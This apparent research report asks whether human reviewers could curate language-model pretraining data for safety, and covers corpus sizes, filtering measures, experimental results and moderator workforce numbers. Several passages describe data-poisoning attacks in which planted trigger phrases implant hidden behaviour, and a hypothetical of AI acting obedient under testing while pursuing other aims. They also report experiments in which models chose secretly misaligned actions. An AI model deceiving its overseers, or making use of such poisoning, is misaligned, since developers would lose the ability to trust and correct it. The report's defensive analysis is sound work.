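# Could human reviewers curate AI pretraining data for safety?

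## What it means to curate a pretraining corpus for safety

A large language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of its training. In this phase, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents called the pretraining corpus. Later phases teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, but by then it has already learned from whatever the corpus contained. Curating a corpus for safety means deciding, before pretraining starts, which documents to exclude because of what a model might learn from them.

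Developers leave nearly all of those decisions to software, but social media companies employ many people to make similar decisions about users' posts. Whether people could do the same for training data depends first on how much text there is.

### How big a corpus is

Developers count text in tokens, the units a model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it pretrained its model on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects for its Qwen3 models of the same year, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*.

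Reported pretraining corpora for 2026 models vary widely in size. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 8.2 trillion tokens for a Korean model. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report 17 trillion in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports more than 35 trillion. Most of these numbers come from developers who publish their models' weights, and the corpora behind the strongest closed models could well be larger.

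Models split text into tokens differently, so their token counts are not directly comparable. The 12.5 trillion tokens reported in *Motif 3* (2026) would come to more than 15 trillion with the other tokenizers its developers compared. Developers also train models on the same text more than once. The American company Reflection trained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the amount of unique text as 13.7 trillion. A reviewer would have to read a repeated page only once, so the count of unique tokens is the one to use for estimating human labour.

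### From web crawl to training data

Most of this text comes from the open web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, according to the research group Epoch AI. Developers add source code, books, scientific papers, licensed collections, and synthetic text written by other models.

Reflection's account of Beam is unusually detailed about what happens next. The company began with 245 billion raw web pages, from Common Crawl and commercial crawls, and put them through roughly these steps:

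1. Extraction. A parser pulled the readable text out of each page's code. For PDF files, a separate model transcribed images of the pages.
2. Exact deduplication. Software computed a fingerprint of each text and dropped identical copies, which left 97 billion documents.
3. Sorting and near-deduplication. Classifiers sorted the documents into mathematics, code, science, other English and non-English. Removing near-copies then cut the first four groups from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion.
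4. Quality filtering by rule. Simple tests, such as document length and average word length, brought the total down to 19.5 trillion.
5. Quality filtering by classifier. Small models scored the remaining text for quality, and 9.7 trillion tokens survived.

Fewer than one in eleven of the tokens present at the third step remained at the end, so people reviewing the text after quality filtering would face a small fraction of what they would face before it. That would still be a lot of text. Dividing the 111 trillion tokens by the 97 billion documents gives an average of at least 1,100 tokens per document, or a page or two of print.

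None of those five steps filters for safety. Reflection also filtered out harmful content and personal information, which has to be done separately because the quality of a page's writing doesn't show whether it is dangerous. The company's test set for its quality classifier included well-written documents on taboo subjects, to check that the classifier scored the writing and not the topic. Better quality filtering can also leave more hazardous material for the safety filter to catch. Reflection found that the usual rules would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens in the technical web text it chose to keep, and technical text probably contains most of the hazardous knowledge.

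People took part in this process indirectly. Reflection's staff wrote instructions for a language model that rated quality, and checked its ratings against a small hand-picked set of documents. The model then labelled several hundred thousand documents, and a much smaller classifier trained on those labels scored the web text.

### Five kinds of text to keep out

"Harmful" covers at least five different things here, and they ask for different knowledge from whoever reads the page.

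Illegal material is the most familiar kind of unsafe text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website that explains how to buy drugs on darknet markets, and contrasts it with an IBM page about ethical hacking. A reviewer must know the relevant country's law, including when describing a crime counts as taking part in it. Some text, such as sexual material about children, may be illegal even to store, which limits who can review it.

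Abusive or toxic text includes hatred, harassment and encouragement of self-harm. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a page on how to vomit quickly and quietly, which they label "toxic". Clinical guidelines on eating disorders use much of the same vocabulary but belong in the corpus, and the researchers would label them "topical" because the writer's intent is different. So a reviewer has to judge intent, and often has to know the slang and politics of the community that produced the page.

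Hazardous technical knowledge is harder for a layperson to recognize. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers removed all viral proteins and their evolutionary relatives from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose, and the models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. A layperson would see each of those proteins as a string of letters. The closest equivalent in an ordinary corpus would be a hazardous methods section in a virology paper, which contains no offensive words and which only a specialist could tell from harmless ones.

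Some text that is harmless to human readers may teach a model to misbehave. For example, a forum thread might work out how an AI system could act obediently while its developers test it and pursue other aims afterwards. No platform would take the thread down. To decide whether it belongs in the corpus, a reviewer would need to know what models learn from such discussions, which researchers have not settled.

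An attacker might plant text by publishing many web pages in which the same odd phrase always comes just before the same false claim, hoping that a crawler collects them and a model learns the connection. Any one of these pages looks like ordinary web junk, so to notice the attack a reviewer would have to see the others too and know what sort of pattern to search for.

Content moderators, who apply a platform's rules to users' posts, have relevant experience with illegal and abusive text, but they may not be able to handle the other three.

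### Three ways to use reviewers

"Human review" can mean very different amounts of reading. In full review, a person looks at every document in the corpus. In flag review, a person looks only at documents that an automated filter has flagged. In an audit, people check a random sample to estimate how much harmful text remains.

A long forum thread about dieting might contain forty harmless posts, followed by one explaining how to hide an eating disorder from a doctor.

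Under full review, a reviewer reads everything, including the thread. Whether the thread stays in the corpus depends on whether the reviewer is still paying attention at post forty-one.

Under flag review, the filter screens the thread first and a reviewer sees it only if it is flagged, so reviewers can correct the filter's false alarms but can't find what it missed. HarmFormer, the classifier that Mendu and colleagues built for web pages, takes in 1,024 tokens. A filter with that limit might never reach the bad post, and the thread would then enter the corpus without human review. If the filter does flag the thread, a reviewer can confirm the removal, or perhaps cut the one post and keep the rest.

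In an audit, the reviewers will almost certainly not read the thread. If they sample 10,000 documents from a corpus of ten billion, each document has a one-in-a-million chance of selection. Their verdict on any single thread hardly matters, because they use the sample to estimate how much of the corpus is harmful. If they find 30 harmful documents in the 10,000, they can estimate that about 0.3% of the corpus, or some 30 million documents, is harmful, with a plausible range of 0.2–0.4%. The developer then knows that the filter needs work, but not which other documents are harmful.

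The rarer something is, the harder it is to audit for, because a random sample may contain no examples. Reflection had this problem when it tested a detector for garbled page transcriptions, so it sampled more of the pages that looked risky and gave each of them less weight in the totals to compensate. Auditors could look for harmful text in the same way.

### Measuring mistakes

Four measures describe how well a filter or a reviewer does, and an invented example shows them best. A filter goes through a million documents, of which 10,000 are harmful:

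| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 9,900 | 17,900 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 980,100 | 982,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all documents that are harmful under a stated definition, here 1%. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter catches, here 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, here 8,000 of 17,900, or about 45%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags, here 9,900 of 990,000, or 1%. With flag review, people would read the 17,900 flagged documents and could restore the 9,900 harmless ones, but the 2,000 harmful documents that the filter missed would stay in the corpus.

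It is easy to confuse the false-positive rate with precision, and a filter can look excellent on one and poor on the other. If *p* is prevalence, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Reflection's detector for garbled pages had 92% recall, wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean pages, and reached 89.5% precision. These figures imply that about one page in 180 was garbled. If a safety filter had the same recall and false-positive rate but its target appeared in only one document in 10,000, its precision would be about 13%, and most of the documents reviewers checked would be false alarms.

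The prevalence of harmful content depends on how it is defined. Mendu and colleagues had a language model label three million pages, and it marked 4.1% of Common Crawl as toxic. The shares were 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, two public datasets made by cleaning Common Crawl. The model marked a further 10.6% of FineWeb as topical, meaning that the pages touch on a sensitive subject. A developer who wanted to remove those pages too would have to find up to 14.5% of the dataset instead of 3.9%, and would lose a lot of news, medicine and history.

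### What developers report doing

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, the broadest look at actual practice, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, with models up to 2024. They sorted the methods for keeping out harmful content into eight groups. Some developers chose respectable sources such as Wikipedia. Others used lists of banned words or blocked websites, or trained classifiers to recognise toxic text. Some offered little more than an assurance, like Google's statement for Gemini that it would "perform safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies". For ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, the researchers found no mention of such filtering in the reports they read.

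The paper lists only three models under "human-in-the-loop", and in the two it describes, people chose sources or produced examples rather than reading through a corpus. For BLOOM, an open multilingual model, volunteers at research hackathons drew up a list of web domains worth crawling. For Google's LaMDA, crowd-workers wrote prompts for a set of questions and answers labelled for harm.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that developers had become less open about their filters over time, and the newer reports do little to reverse that. DeepSeek states in its V4 model card that it uses "technical methods" to acquire and filter public data. Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba a zero for disclosure of how it acquires data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* is more specific about one narrow step, in which software replaces email addresses and phone numbers with neutral placeholders in text that the company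 collected itself. The company reviews the detection rules for false positives but does not review the documents themselves, much like the human part of Reflection's quality filtering.

The curation that developers describe is almost entirely automated, though some may have people read flagged documents without reporting it. Mendu and colleagues give the usual reason, that manual curation of datasets with trillions of tokens is "infeasible". They offer no calculation, and the claim only really applies to reviewing the full dataset. Their own project relied on human labels. Two experts judged 491 web pages, and the researchers used those judgements to test the prompt then used to label three million.

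### What would count as a yes

"Could human reviewers do it?" is too vague to answer unless we split it into five narrower questions and ask each one separately about full review, flag review and audits.

1. Are there enough people? The measure is the person-year, taken here as 1,600 productive hours or 230 shifts. The number of person-years that the reading requires has to fit within the number of moderators and data annotators (workers who label data for AI systems) who exist or whom companies could plausibly hire, and for hazardous science within the much smaller number of specialists.
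2. Is the cost acceptable? A wage bill that would be absurd for a small laboratory might be a modest item in the budget of a company that spends billions on computing.
3. Are reviewers accurate enough? Their recall and false-positive rate belong in the same kind of table as a filter's. It also matters how often two reviewers give the same document the same label, because if they frequently disagree, no one can say with much confidence what the right label was.
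4. Is the harm to workers tolerable? Flag review in particular would hand people a concentrated stream of the worst material in the corpus.
5. Do people add anything to filters alone? The fair comparison is with a filter on which the developer has spent the same money, and not with no filter at all.

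## How clean a corpus has to be

Reviewers and filters both miss some harmful text. Whether either is good enough depends on how much can stay in a corpus before it affects the model.

Suppose that one document in 10,000 is hazardous, in a corpus of ten billion. That makes a million hazardous documents, and reviewers with 99% recall would leave 10,000 of them. If *p* is prevalence and *r* is recall, the share of the corpus that remains harmful, or the residue, is roughly

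residue = *p*(1 − *r*).

In this example, the harmful documents left in the corpus make up one in a million, or 10,000 in total. It isn't obvious whether their effect on a model depends on their share of the corpus or their number. Adding harmless documents would dilute the effect only if it depends on the share.

Experiments have found three relations between the amount of harmful text in the training data and harm in the model. Sometimes the relation is gradual, and a model trained on less of the text learns less from it. Sometimes a small fixed amount is enough to cause the harm, so removing most of the text may not help. Sometimes the relation is reversed, and a model trained on some harmful text is easier to control than one trained on almost none.

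### Where less text means less harm

A simple way to study the effect of missed documents is to choose an easily labelled subject, let a known share of it past the filter, and measure what the model learns. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this by training models on short stories in English and Spanish and treating the Spanish as the material to remove. The models had 64 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Because the researchers had made the Spanish stories by machine translation, they knew the correct label for every story, unlike anyone filtering web data.

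The models' grasp of Spanish improved quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through the filter. A filter that missed 1% of the Spanish, about 7 million tokens, gave a measurably worse result than a perfect one. If one token in 10,000 is hazardous in a corpus of 15 trillion, a filter with 99% recall would leave 15 million hazardous tokens. That looks inadequate on the count alone, but those tokens might teach a model much less than the Spanish stories did, because they would be scattered over many subjects and mixed with a million times as much other text.

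The damage grows gradually as more documents are missed, but not every missed document does equal damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and randomly flipped some of their filter's labels. The first few errors weakened the filtering a lot, and further errors had less and less effect.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) measures a similar curve, though in training runs on only about 5,000 examples. A filter had to pick out the roughly 1,250 examples that showed an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy. With no errors, the average leakage score (higher means more of the trait got through) was about 22. It rose to 30 when the filter missed 5% of the bad examples, to 44 when it missed 25%, and to 59 when it missed half. Each additional percentage point of misses raised the score by about 1.5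 points between 0% and 5%, and by about 0.6 between 25% and 50%. If pretraining follows the same curve, raising recall from 95% to 100% would reduce leakage more than raising it from 50% to 55%.

In the same experiment, wrongly flagging good examples changed the score very little, so for safety alone, a cautious reviewer who removes too much is better than a lenient one. But a developer must also consider what the model loses. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filtering for quality rather than safety, reports that with enough computing power "no filter can be the best filter". Large models can apparently use text that developers usually throw away.

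Even a reviewer who labels every document correctly may leave unwanted knowledge in the corpus. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep out biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Removing only the biology articles worked less well than also removing those on medicine, chemistry and the environment, because articles on neighbouring subjects contain biology too. With the stricter filter, however, the model also lost more of its legitimate knowledge of those subjects. Anyone who keeps or removes whole documents faces the same choice between leaving in unwanted knowledge and losing legitimate knowledge.

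Shilov and colleagues tested a way to reduce the effect of missed documents. During training, they let text labelled as unwanted change only a small, dedicated part of the model, and deleted that part at the end. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly affected the same part. In one run the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, and the finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on under a million. On Wikipedia, the method slowed training by about 6%. If it works in large models, reviewers could safely miss many more documents, but the evidence so far comes from very small models.

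Results for real hazards are more mixed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the research so far that filtering works for entire fields of science or engineering but does not build durable safeguards for narrower scientific topics. They also consider it unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering. A developer may discover that the filtering was too weak only after a long training run, and may then have to start again.

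### Why zero may not be zero

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model several times, changing the share of training images that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to draw out unsafe images, and ran the classifier on the resulting images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
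|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The curve is again steepest at the clean end. All the increase came from prompts written to elicit unsafe images. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of the images from every version were unsafe, so an ordinary user would not have noticed a difference.

This experiment suggests that the share of unsafe images in a training set matters more than their number. Two of the training sets contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, one among eight million images and the other among one million. The model trained on the larger set produced 20.6% unsafe outputs, and the model trained on the smaller set produced 26.2%. Training for twice as long on a set with 0.6% unsafe images, which doubled the number of times the model saw them, barely changed the share of unsafe outputs.

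As the top row shows, 16.6% of outputs were still unsafe when the classifier had passed every image in the training set. In case the classifier had missed some unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter set in which four different classifiers had to agree that each image was safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images but lowered unsafe outputs only to 13.6%. Training on real web images that had passed the original classifier gave 23.1% unsafe outputs, more than training on the mostly machine-made images in the main experiment.

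The researchers attribute this to the model's ability to combine harmless things it has learned into something unsafe. A model that can draw people, blood and knives can draw a stabbing without having trained on a picture of one. Part of the problem lay outside the training images. Replacing the component that processes the prompt with one trained for safety lowered the rate for the 0% set from 16.6% to 9.6%. Human reviewers could not have fixed either problem by checking the images more carefully.

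Nudity and sexual content in the outputs closely followed the share of unsafe training images, but hate and self-harm did not. The benefit of clean data was partly temporary. When the researchers trained the 0% model further on attractive, entirely safe pictures, the share of its outputs that were unsafe rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, though it stayed safer than models that had started with unsafe data.

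Text may behave differently from images, but Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that passes a filter.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Some researchers worry that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people will learn that AI systems behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on the ordinary mix of web text. For another, they used a word list to remove nearly all discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary mix plus about 1% machine-written documents. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

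The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. About two thirds of the questions came from articles and similar sources, and the machine-written documents described situations like those. The rest came from textbooks, and no added documents matched them. The models chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what the developers want, at these rates:

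| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary mix plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary mix plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but far less than adding good examples. Once those were in, filtering out the other AI discussion made little difference. The effect of the good examples carried over to the textbook questions, but the effect of the bad examples did not. The good examples also still had an effect after later training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with the ordinary mix.

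The experiment provides less evidence about how much of this text a developer could safely leave in. The word list flagged 9.3% of the main corpus, including a lot of harmless writing about AI. Tice and colleagues didn't test removing only half of the flagged text, so nobody knows whether removing just the worst tenth would have brought most of the benefit. They also ran each condition only once, and their test had models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. Even so, their results give little reason to pay people to find every story about a treacherous robot.

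### When a few hundred documents are enough

A corpus has to be much cleaner if someone has deliberately planted text in it. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden behaviour, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The attack did not succeed with 100 planted documents.

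For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training text. A quality filter with an error rate that low would be excellent for ordinary use, but it might do nothing to stop a planted attack.

The recall a developer needs depends on how many documents the attacker planted, which the developer doesn't know, so no fixed recall below 100% is safe against every attacker. If the attacker planted 1,000, a filter has to catch more than 75% to leave fewer than 250, and more than 90% to leave fewer than 100. With 10,000 planted documents, those figures rise to 97.5% and 99%.

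The number of planted examples matters here, whereas the image experiment depended on the share of unsafe images. One likely reason is that ordinary text rarely contains anything that would teach the model a different response to the planted pattern, so adding more of it doesn't weaken the lesson much. Unsafe images, by contrast, share their subjects with millions of safe ones, which can teach the model a different response. Souly and colleagues found, however, that further training on clean text alone could weaken a planted behaviour, but slowly and by differing amounts.

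If hazardous knowledge works like planted text, filtering gets harder as corpora grow. A corpus ten times as large will contain roughly ten times as many hazardous documents, so reviewers would have to cut the share they miss to a tenth to leave the same number behind. Shilov and colleagues similarly expect that automated filters would need to become more accurate for larger models.

Thresholds can also help the developer. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and counted how many of the facts models trained on the mixture could recite. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of them when biographies made up 30% of the text, but got about 80% right when they made up 40%. A smaller model learned almost nothing from the biographies at a 20% share, even after training on each one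 about 3,000 times.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it on whatever most improves its predictions overall. Below a certain share of the training data, learning the biographies improves predictions less than using that capacity on other text. This suggests that a model might learn almost nothing from hazardous text left after filtering if the amount is small enough, so a filter could succeed without being perfect.

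Developers shouldn't rely on that threshold too heavily. Gu and colleagues also found that it falls as models grow, so a residue too small to teach a small model might be enough to teach a large one. Models also learned more from a small share of the data when it covered fewer facts and repeated each one more often. One dangerous procedure copied onto hundreds of pages would therefore be a bigger problem than hundreds of procedures that each appear once. Invented birthdays also don't help a model predict anything else, whereas hazardous chemistry overlaps with ordinary chemistry, which does.

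### When some exposure helps

Removing all abusive language from a corpus may be the wrong goal. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on C4, a cleaned web dataset, mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training each version twice.

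Before any correction, models trained on more 4chan data generally produced more toxic output. Of the several methods the researchers tried for making the models more polite, the most effective was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it writes. With steering, the models trained on some 4chan data did better than the one trained on none, and a share of about 10% worked best. The scores below are for prompts from a test set called ToxiGen and run from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

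| Correction | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on ranked pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues argue that a model needs examples of toxicity to form a clear internal representation of it. With very few examples, that representation overlaps with others, and suppressing it damages them too. They found some support for this. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity recognized toxic text more accurately in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none. However, strong steering made the model trained on 10% 4chan data noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and weak steering offered a better trade-off.

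The "no 4chan" corpus also contained some toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues found some in C4. The experiment therefore compared a little toxicity with more, and doesn't show what would happen with none. Even in raw Common Crawl, Mendu and colleagues classed only about 4% of the text as toxic. That figure isn't strictly comparable with a share of 4chan text, but if the best share of 4chan text is anywhere near 10%, the ordinary web may not be too toxic for a developer who plans to correct the model later.

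Without steering, the 4chan model was worse, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop users from switching steering off. The models were also small, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share of 4chan data by experiment instead of copying theirs.

Tice and colleagues saw a hint of the same reversal. After identical later training, the model whose data had included extra stories of badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on the ordinary mix. Perhaps a behaviour is easier to train out of a model that can already recognize it.

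Hazardous knowledge seems to be different. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data, then taught the models to refuse medical questions. Models trained without individual medical tokens learned this better than an unfiltered model, but models trained without whole medical documents learned it badly. A model can refuse a question because the subject is unfamiliar, but insults are harder to recognize because most consist of familiar words.

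### What if the model can look it up?

One objection to filtering is that a model can still use a hazardous paper it wasn't trained on, either by finding it through a search engine or because a user pastes it into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering leaves this route open and expect their own method to have the same weakness. A stronger objection is that developers need good monitoring or a model that reliably refuses to prevent misuse of what the model finds, and a developer who had those might not need to filter the corpus at all.

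The usual reply is that none of these defences is reliable enough to use alone. Both research teams treat filtering as one layer among several, and Rathi and Radford add that the layers can help each other. A model that doesn't already know a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives monitoring software more chances to detect what the model is doing. Someone without expertise may also not know which paper to paste in.

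The advantage of filtering is clearest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily disable safety software running alongside such a model, and can undo its refusals with further training. Knowledge the model never acquired is harder to add. A determined user can still give the model suitable documents, but has to find them first.

The objection does make a perfectly clean corpus less valuable. If a hazardous page is easy to find online, removing its last few copies from the corpus will do little to keep the information from a model that can search the web. This doesn't apply to planted text, which harms the model during training, or to text that is illegal to possess.

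### How much could stay in

The limits below are judgements based on these experiments. No one has tested them on models as large as those leading companies now train.

| Target | Residue that could be tolerated | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal material | None where possessing it is a crime. Unknown for other material, such as guides to buying drugs. | The strict limit is legal and doesn't depend on experiments. Friedrich and colleagues could not lawfully train on illegal images to measure their effect. |
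| Abusive or toxic text | A few percent of the corpus, perhaps up to 10%, if the developer corrects the model afterwards. | Moderate. Li and colleagues found the effect with several kinds of correction, but only in small models. |
| Hazardous technical knowledge | Probably less than 1% of the hazardous text, which means recall above 99%. | Good that misses matter, weak on the number. Shilov and colleagues used tiny models and harmless subjects, and Casper and colleagues consider the effect of model size unclear. |
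| Text that may teach a model to misbehave | Possibly all of it, if the developer adds enough examples of good behaviour. | Weak. It rests mainly on Tice and colleagues, with one run per condition and multiple-choice tests. |
| Planted text | Fewer than 100 documents from any one attack, whatever the size of the corpus. | Strong for the simple behaviour that Souly and colleagues tested in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Other attacks might need fewer documents. |

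## How many reviewers there are, how fast they work and what they are paid

The content moderation industry is the natural comparison for estimating how many people a developer could have review a corpus. Until 2023, outsiders had to judge the industry's size mostly from what companies chose to announce.

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish a report on their moderation every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports must cover the moderation teams, including their qualifications and languages. Companies chose their own format at first but have had to use a common template since July 2025.

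### The European headcounts

The best collection of these numbers for the second half of 2025 is *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study of eight social media platforms by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. The trade publication Social Media Today reported newer totals, for the first half of 2026, from Meta's and TikTok's latest filings. YouTube gives no EU total, but Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) has a worldwide one.

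| Platform | Moderators reported | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (Meta) | about 5,900 | first half of 2026 |
| TikTok | 3,738 | first half of 2026 |
| LinkedIn | 1,460 | second half of 2025 |
| Snapchat | 1,430 | second half of 2025 |
| X | 1,059 | second half of 2025 |
| Pinterest | 424 | second half of 2025 |
| YouTube | over 8,600, worldwide | June 2025 |

Without YouTube, the total is about 14,000 people, but they may not all work full time or in Europe. The Danish centre points out that few platforms disclose whether their moderators work full time or a few hours a month, and the rules set no minimum. Many moderators work for outside contractors, and they can be anywhere in the world.

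The counts by language are even harder to interpret, because someone who reviews in three languages can be counted three times. Google counts a person under a language if they reviewed at least ten YouTube videos in it over six months. Its YouTube categories add up to about 12,550 people, far more than the 8,600 full-time equivalents it reports worldwide. Its English category also includes engineers and product managers who support the work. X lists 1,088 moderators for English alone but reports a total of only 1,059.

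Some of the reviewers in the European counts probably spend most of their time on posts from other continents. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 2,154 reviewers for Portuguese and 635 for German, although Facebook had 7.8 million users in Portugal and 32.9 million in Germany. Meta says its Portuguese and Spanish teams cover posts from around the world, so many of the Portuguese-language reviewers presumably review posts from Brazil.

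The European counts also leave out about 4,600 Meta reviewers worldwide who handled material such as nudity, which they can judge without knowing the language. Also missing are people who work only in non-EU languages and everyone who moderates platforms that don't operate in the EU, including the large Chinese ones.

### How many there are worldwide

No one seems to have published a proper census of moderators. The most often repeated estimate, "well over 100,000", is a guess that a former security chief of MySpace gave to the journalist Adrian Chen for a 2014 article in *Wired*.

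Company figures suggest that the order of magnitude is still about right. Social Media Today has cited an older Meta figure of 15,000 content reviewers across Facebook and Instagram. The reviewers in Meta's mid-2025 report add up to about 12,500, excluding those who handle only non-EU content. Adding YouTube's 8,600 would put two of the largest companies above 20,000 combined. TikTok has claimed more than 40,000 "trust and safety professionals" worldwide, and Meta around 40,000 people in "safety and security", but both categories include many employees who never review a post.

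A round figure of 100,000 full-time moderators is therefore a fair definition of "moderation-industry scale", and a generous one if the recent cuts continue. If each worked 1,600 productive hours a year, they would supply 160 million hours of review annually.

That workforce has never had to review everything users post. Meta says its reviewers' queue combines users' reports with posts selected by software. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, and software took down 94.1% of them with no human involved. Moderators do what this report calls flag review. The platforms hired enough people for that, but nothing in the industry's history shows that anyone could staff full review of even one large platform.

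### Which languages they can read

None of the eight platforms in the Danish study has moderators for all 24 official EU languages. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube cover 23 each, X covers nine and Pinterest eight. Even a covered language may have very few moderators. Meta reported 2,961 moderators for Spanish across Facebook and Instagram combined, but three for Estonian, two for Latvian and one for Maltese.

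*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of moderators with the volume of content in each language, because some languages have far more posts to review than others. Languages spoken mainly in the Global South, which in this study include Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, consistently had fewer moderators per unit of content than English. On average, they had 55% of English's level on YouTube and 7.5% on X. Millions of people in the EU post on smaller platforms that have no moderator who reads their language.

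A developer who hired reviewers from the moderation industry would get the same gaps in language coverage. Meta's review teams work in over 80 languages, which is unusually broad, but Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects. For the missing ones, the developer would have to recruit and train new reviewers or have existing ones read machine translations. Google already uses translation tools for some reviews. Translation might be good enough for a drug advertisement, but it could easily lose the slang and coded insults that make some abusive text hard to recognise.

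### A shrinking workforce

TikTok's European numbers show the clearest decline. It reported 6,287 EU moderators at the end of 2023 and 6,354 for the first half of 2024, according to Euronews (2024). The total was 5,807 by December 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. TikTok reported 3,674 for the second half of 2025 and 3,738 for early 2026, which is 41% fewer than at the end of 2023.

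Some of that fall could come from changes in how reviewers are counted. The largest drop, from 5,807 to 3,674, spans the switch to the common template, and the requirements for counting someone as competent in a language became stricter after 2023. These changes probably don't explain the whole fall, since Meta's count also fell after the template was in place, from about 7,700 to about 5,900 in half a year.

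The decline isn't universal. Snapchat's Danish-speaking moderators rose from 15 in 2023 to 56 in 2025, while TikTok's fell from 27 to 11. YouTube's counts for the EU languages added up to about 5,650 in the first half of 2025 and 6,320 in the second, though the template changed between those two reports as well.

Meta has been the most explicit about its plans. In March 2026, it announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that vendors such as Accenture have long supplied Meta with human moderators. AI would take over repetitive review of graphic material, while people would still design and evaluate the systems and make the most consequential decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled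 accounts and reports to the police.

The timetable then seemed to shorten. In May, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts that included staff from its integrity teams, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by the digital rights network APC. In June, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. Hutchinson's headline overstates the plan, because the target is a share of the review work, not of the staff. The target applies to specific content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

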